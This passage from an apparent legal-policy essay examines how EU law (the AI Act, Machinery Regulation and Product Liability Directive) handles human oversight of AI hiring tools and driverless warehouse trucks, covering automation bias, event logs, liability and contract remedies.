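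A small trial can be quick, but it gives only a rough answer. Suppose the employer plants 20 errors among 100 test applications, which the recruiter reviews in less than three and a half hours, and she must catch at least 18 to pass. A recruiter who normally catches 70% of errors would pass only about 4% of the time. However, one who normally catches 90% would fail about 32% of the time, so the employer should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about her.

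The test is also easier than the job. In the test, one application in five is wrong, compared with one in fifty during the diploma fault, and people tend to check less when a system is usually right. At a realistic error rate of 2%, it would take 1,000 applications and about 33 hours of reading to reach the same 20 errors. The mammogram experiment has this weakness too, since the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases. So does the study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in which nine radiologists looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans and the AI raised at least one false alarm in half of the scans. Researchers who use such high error rates may underestimate how far people trust a system that almost never fails.

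### What the logs can show

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified it. The Act has no equally specific list for the hiring program, so its provider could arguably comply without recording how long the recruiter had each application open.

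The one-year record that the Machinery Regulation requires for self-evolving systems could show that a truck failed to detect a person. The Regulation also requires records of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. But it doesn't expressly require a record of when the supervisor opened an alert, so these records may not show whether anyone was watching.

Where the time stamps exist, they can disprove oversight more easily than they can prove it. A recruiter who released 60 applications in two minutes cannot have read them, but one who took two hours may have read every line or spent the time on something else. A lack of overrides is also ambiguous unless the employer knows the program's error rate. Suppose the program is wrong 2% of the time and a careful recruiter would catch 70% of the errors. She would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding nothing to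 change in 600 outputs, so a log with no changes would strongly suggest that she is not checking properly.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain why such patterns matter in court. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer could have made the same mistake without a machine. Recreating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the documentation, the information given to overseers, and time stamps that suggest a lack of attention. They also argue that a provider should have to check whether its warning about automation bias works, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If so, evidence that the bias occurred could help show that the provider had failed.

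### Who pays when somebody gets hurt

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for Member States to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect even if they were not careless. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property, except property used only for work.

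A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the relevant safety rules. A recital adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This matches machinery law, which ranks information to users last.

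The Directive also helps injured people prove their case, as Bauer notes. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

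However, disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act lets companies delete some logs after six months. A company that does so may comply with the Act and still have no evidence that its overseer was paying attention.

The Directive does not make an employer liable merely for using a product badly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to presume, under certain conditions, that a company's failure to use or monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions led to the harmful output. The manual would have become important evidence against deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, and claims against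 employers now depend mainly on national law.

The lost proposal did not cover cases where an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. Wilson and colleagues say this gap creates an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop without giving details.

### Three versions of one accident

Suppose a visiting lorry driver is standing in an otherwise empty aisle when the load on a driverless truck slips and pins his leg. The truck stops and sends an alert, but the supervisor doesn't open it for 15 minutes, and the delay makes the injury worse. If a defect made the load slip, the manufacturer may be liable whatever the manual contains. The manual matters mainly in deciding who is responsible for the additional harm caused by the delay.

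**The manual set no response time and no limit on the number of trucks.** The lorry driver could argue that the truck was defective because its instructions omitted a protective measure that the user had to take. His case would be strongest if the manufacturer's risk assessment assumed a quick response, because leaving the need for one out of the manual would probably break a mandatory safety rule. He would still need to show that the omission contributed to the delay, and the manufacturer might reply that this employer would have ignored a figure in the manual anyway.

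The employer cannot rely on the silence either. It knew how many trucks it had assigned to one supervisor, and national law will usually require it to take reasonable care of visitors. If the supervisor spent those 15 minutes answering earlier alerts, the supervisor seems to have done nothing wrong.

**The manual was unrealistic.** It allowed twelve trucks per supervisor but required an answer to every alert within ten seconds. Under the queueing formula for the example fleet, about 57% of alerts would wait more than ten seconds even if the supervisor never left the screen. The manufacturer could have calculated this before the sale, so late answers were a foreseeable part of using the product. The employer could have seen them in its own records after a week.

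An impossible deadline can be worse for the supervisor than no deadline, because a lawyer for either company could point out that the supervisor missed it by almost 15 minutes. The supervisor could respond with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, under which a person is morally responsible only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. A supervisor who was busy with another alert had no real chance to answer this one in time. Courts don't have to adopt this definition, but they could similarly ask what the supervisor could have done.

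**The employer ignored the manual.** The manual limited each supervisor to twelve trucks and set a ten-minute deadline, but the employer assigned them twenty each. At that number, the average wait grows without limit. The employer is the obvious defendant, but the manufacturer may share the liability because this misuse was foreseeable and its software could have blocked it. If the product was defective, the employer's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the lorry driver, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of that from the employer.

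If instead the employer followed the manual but the supervisor was watching a film, the supervisor is at fault. Under many national laws, though, the employer must pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. Criminal law may focus on the individual. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The car's human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

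The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. The term only partly fits the Tempe case, because the operator could have watched the road and was not supposed to look at her phone. But Uber had given her a dull task to do alone and rarely checked how she did it. A manual that names a supervisor and sets a deadline but omits the employer's duties could shift blame onto the supervisor in much the same way.

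### Claims without an injury

A rejected job applicant has fewer options than the lorry driver, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The applicant would have to use laws on equal treatment or data protection. Under equal treatment law, the employer may have to disprove discrimination once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it.

Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender's final choice depended heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from this ruling that an employer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions in this sense. A log showing two-second approvals could then help the applicant prove that the recruiter's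 decision was a formality.

An employer that buys the program can also protect itself by contract. Bauer proposes that a provider show confidence in its human backup by promising to pay if the backup fails. The payment has to exceed the loss because the customer can't prove every failure. If each failure costs €10,000 and the customer can prove half of them, the payment must be at least €20,000 to cover the losses on average. If the tool that checks the output uses the same underlying AI model as the system that produced it, both may make the same mistake, so the customer can prove fewer failures and the payment must be larger.

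Courts may not enforce such a sum. English courts, for instance, can strike down an agreed payment that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted that a customer has a legitimate interest in keeping human experts able to step in.
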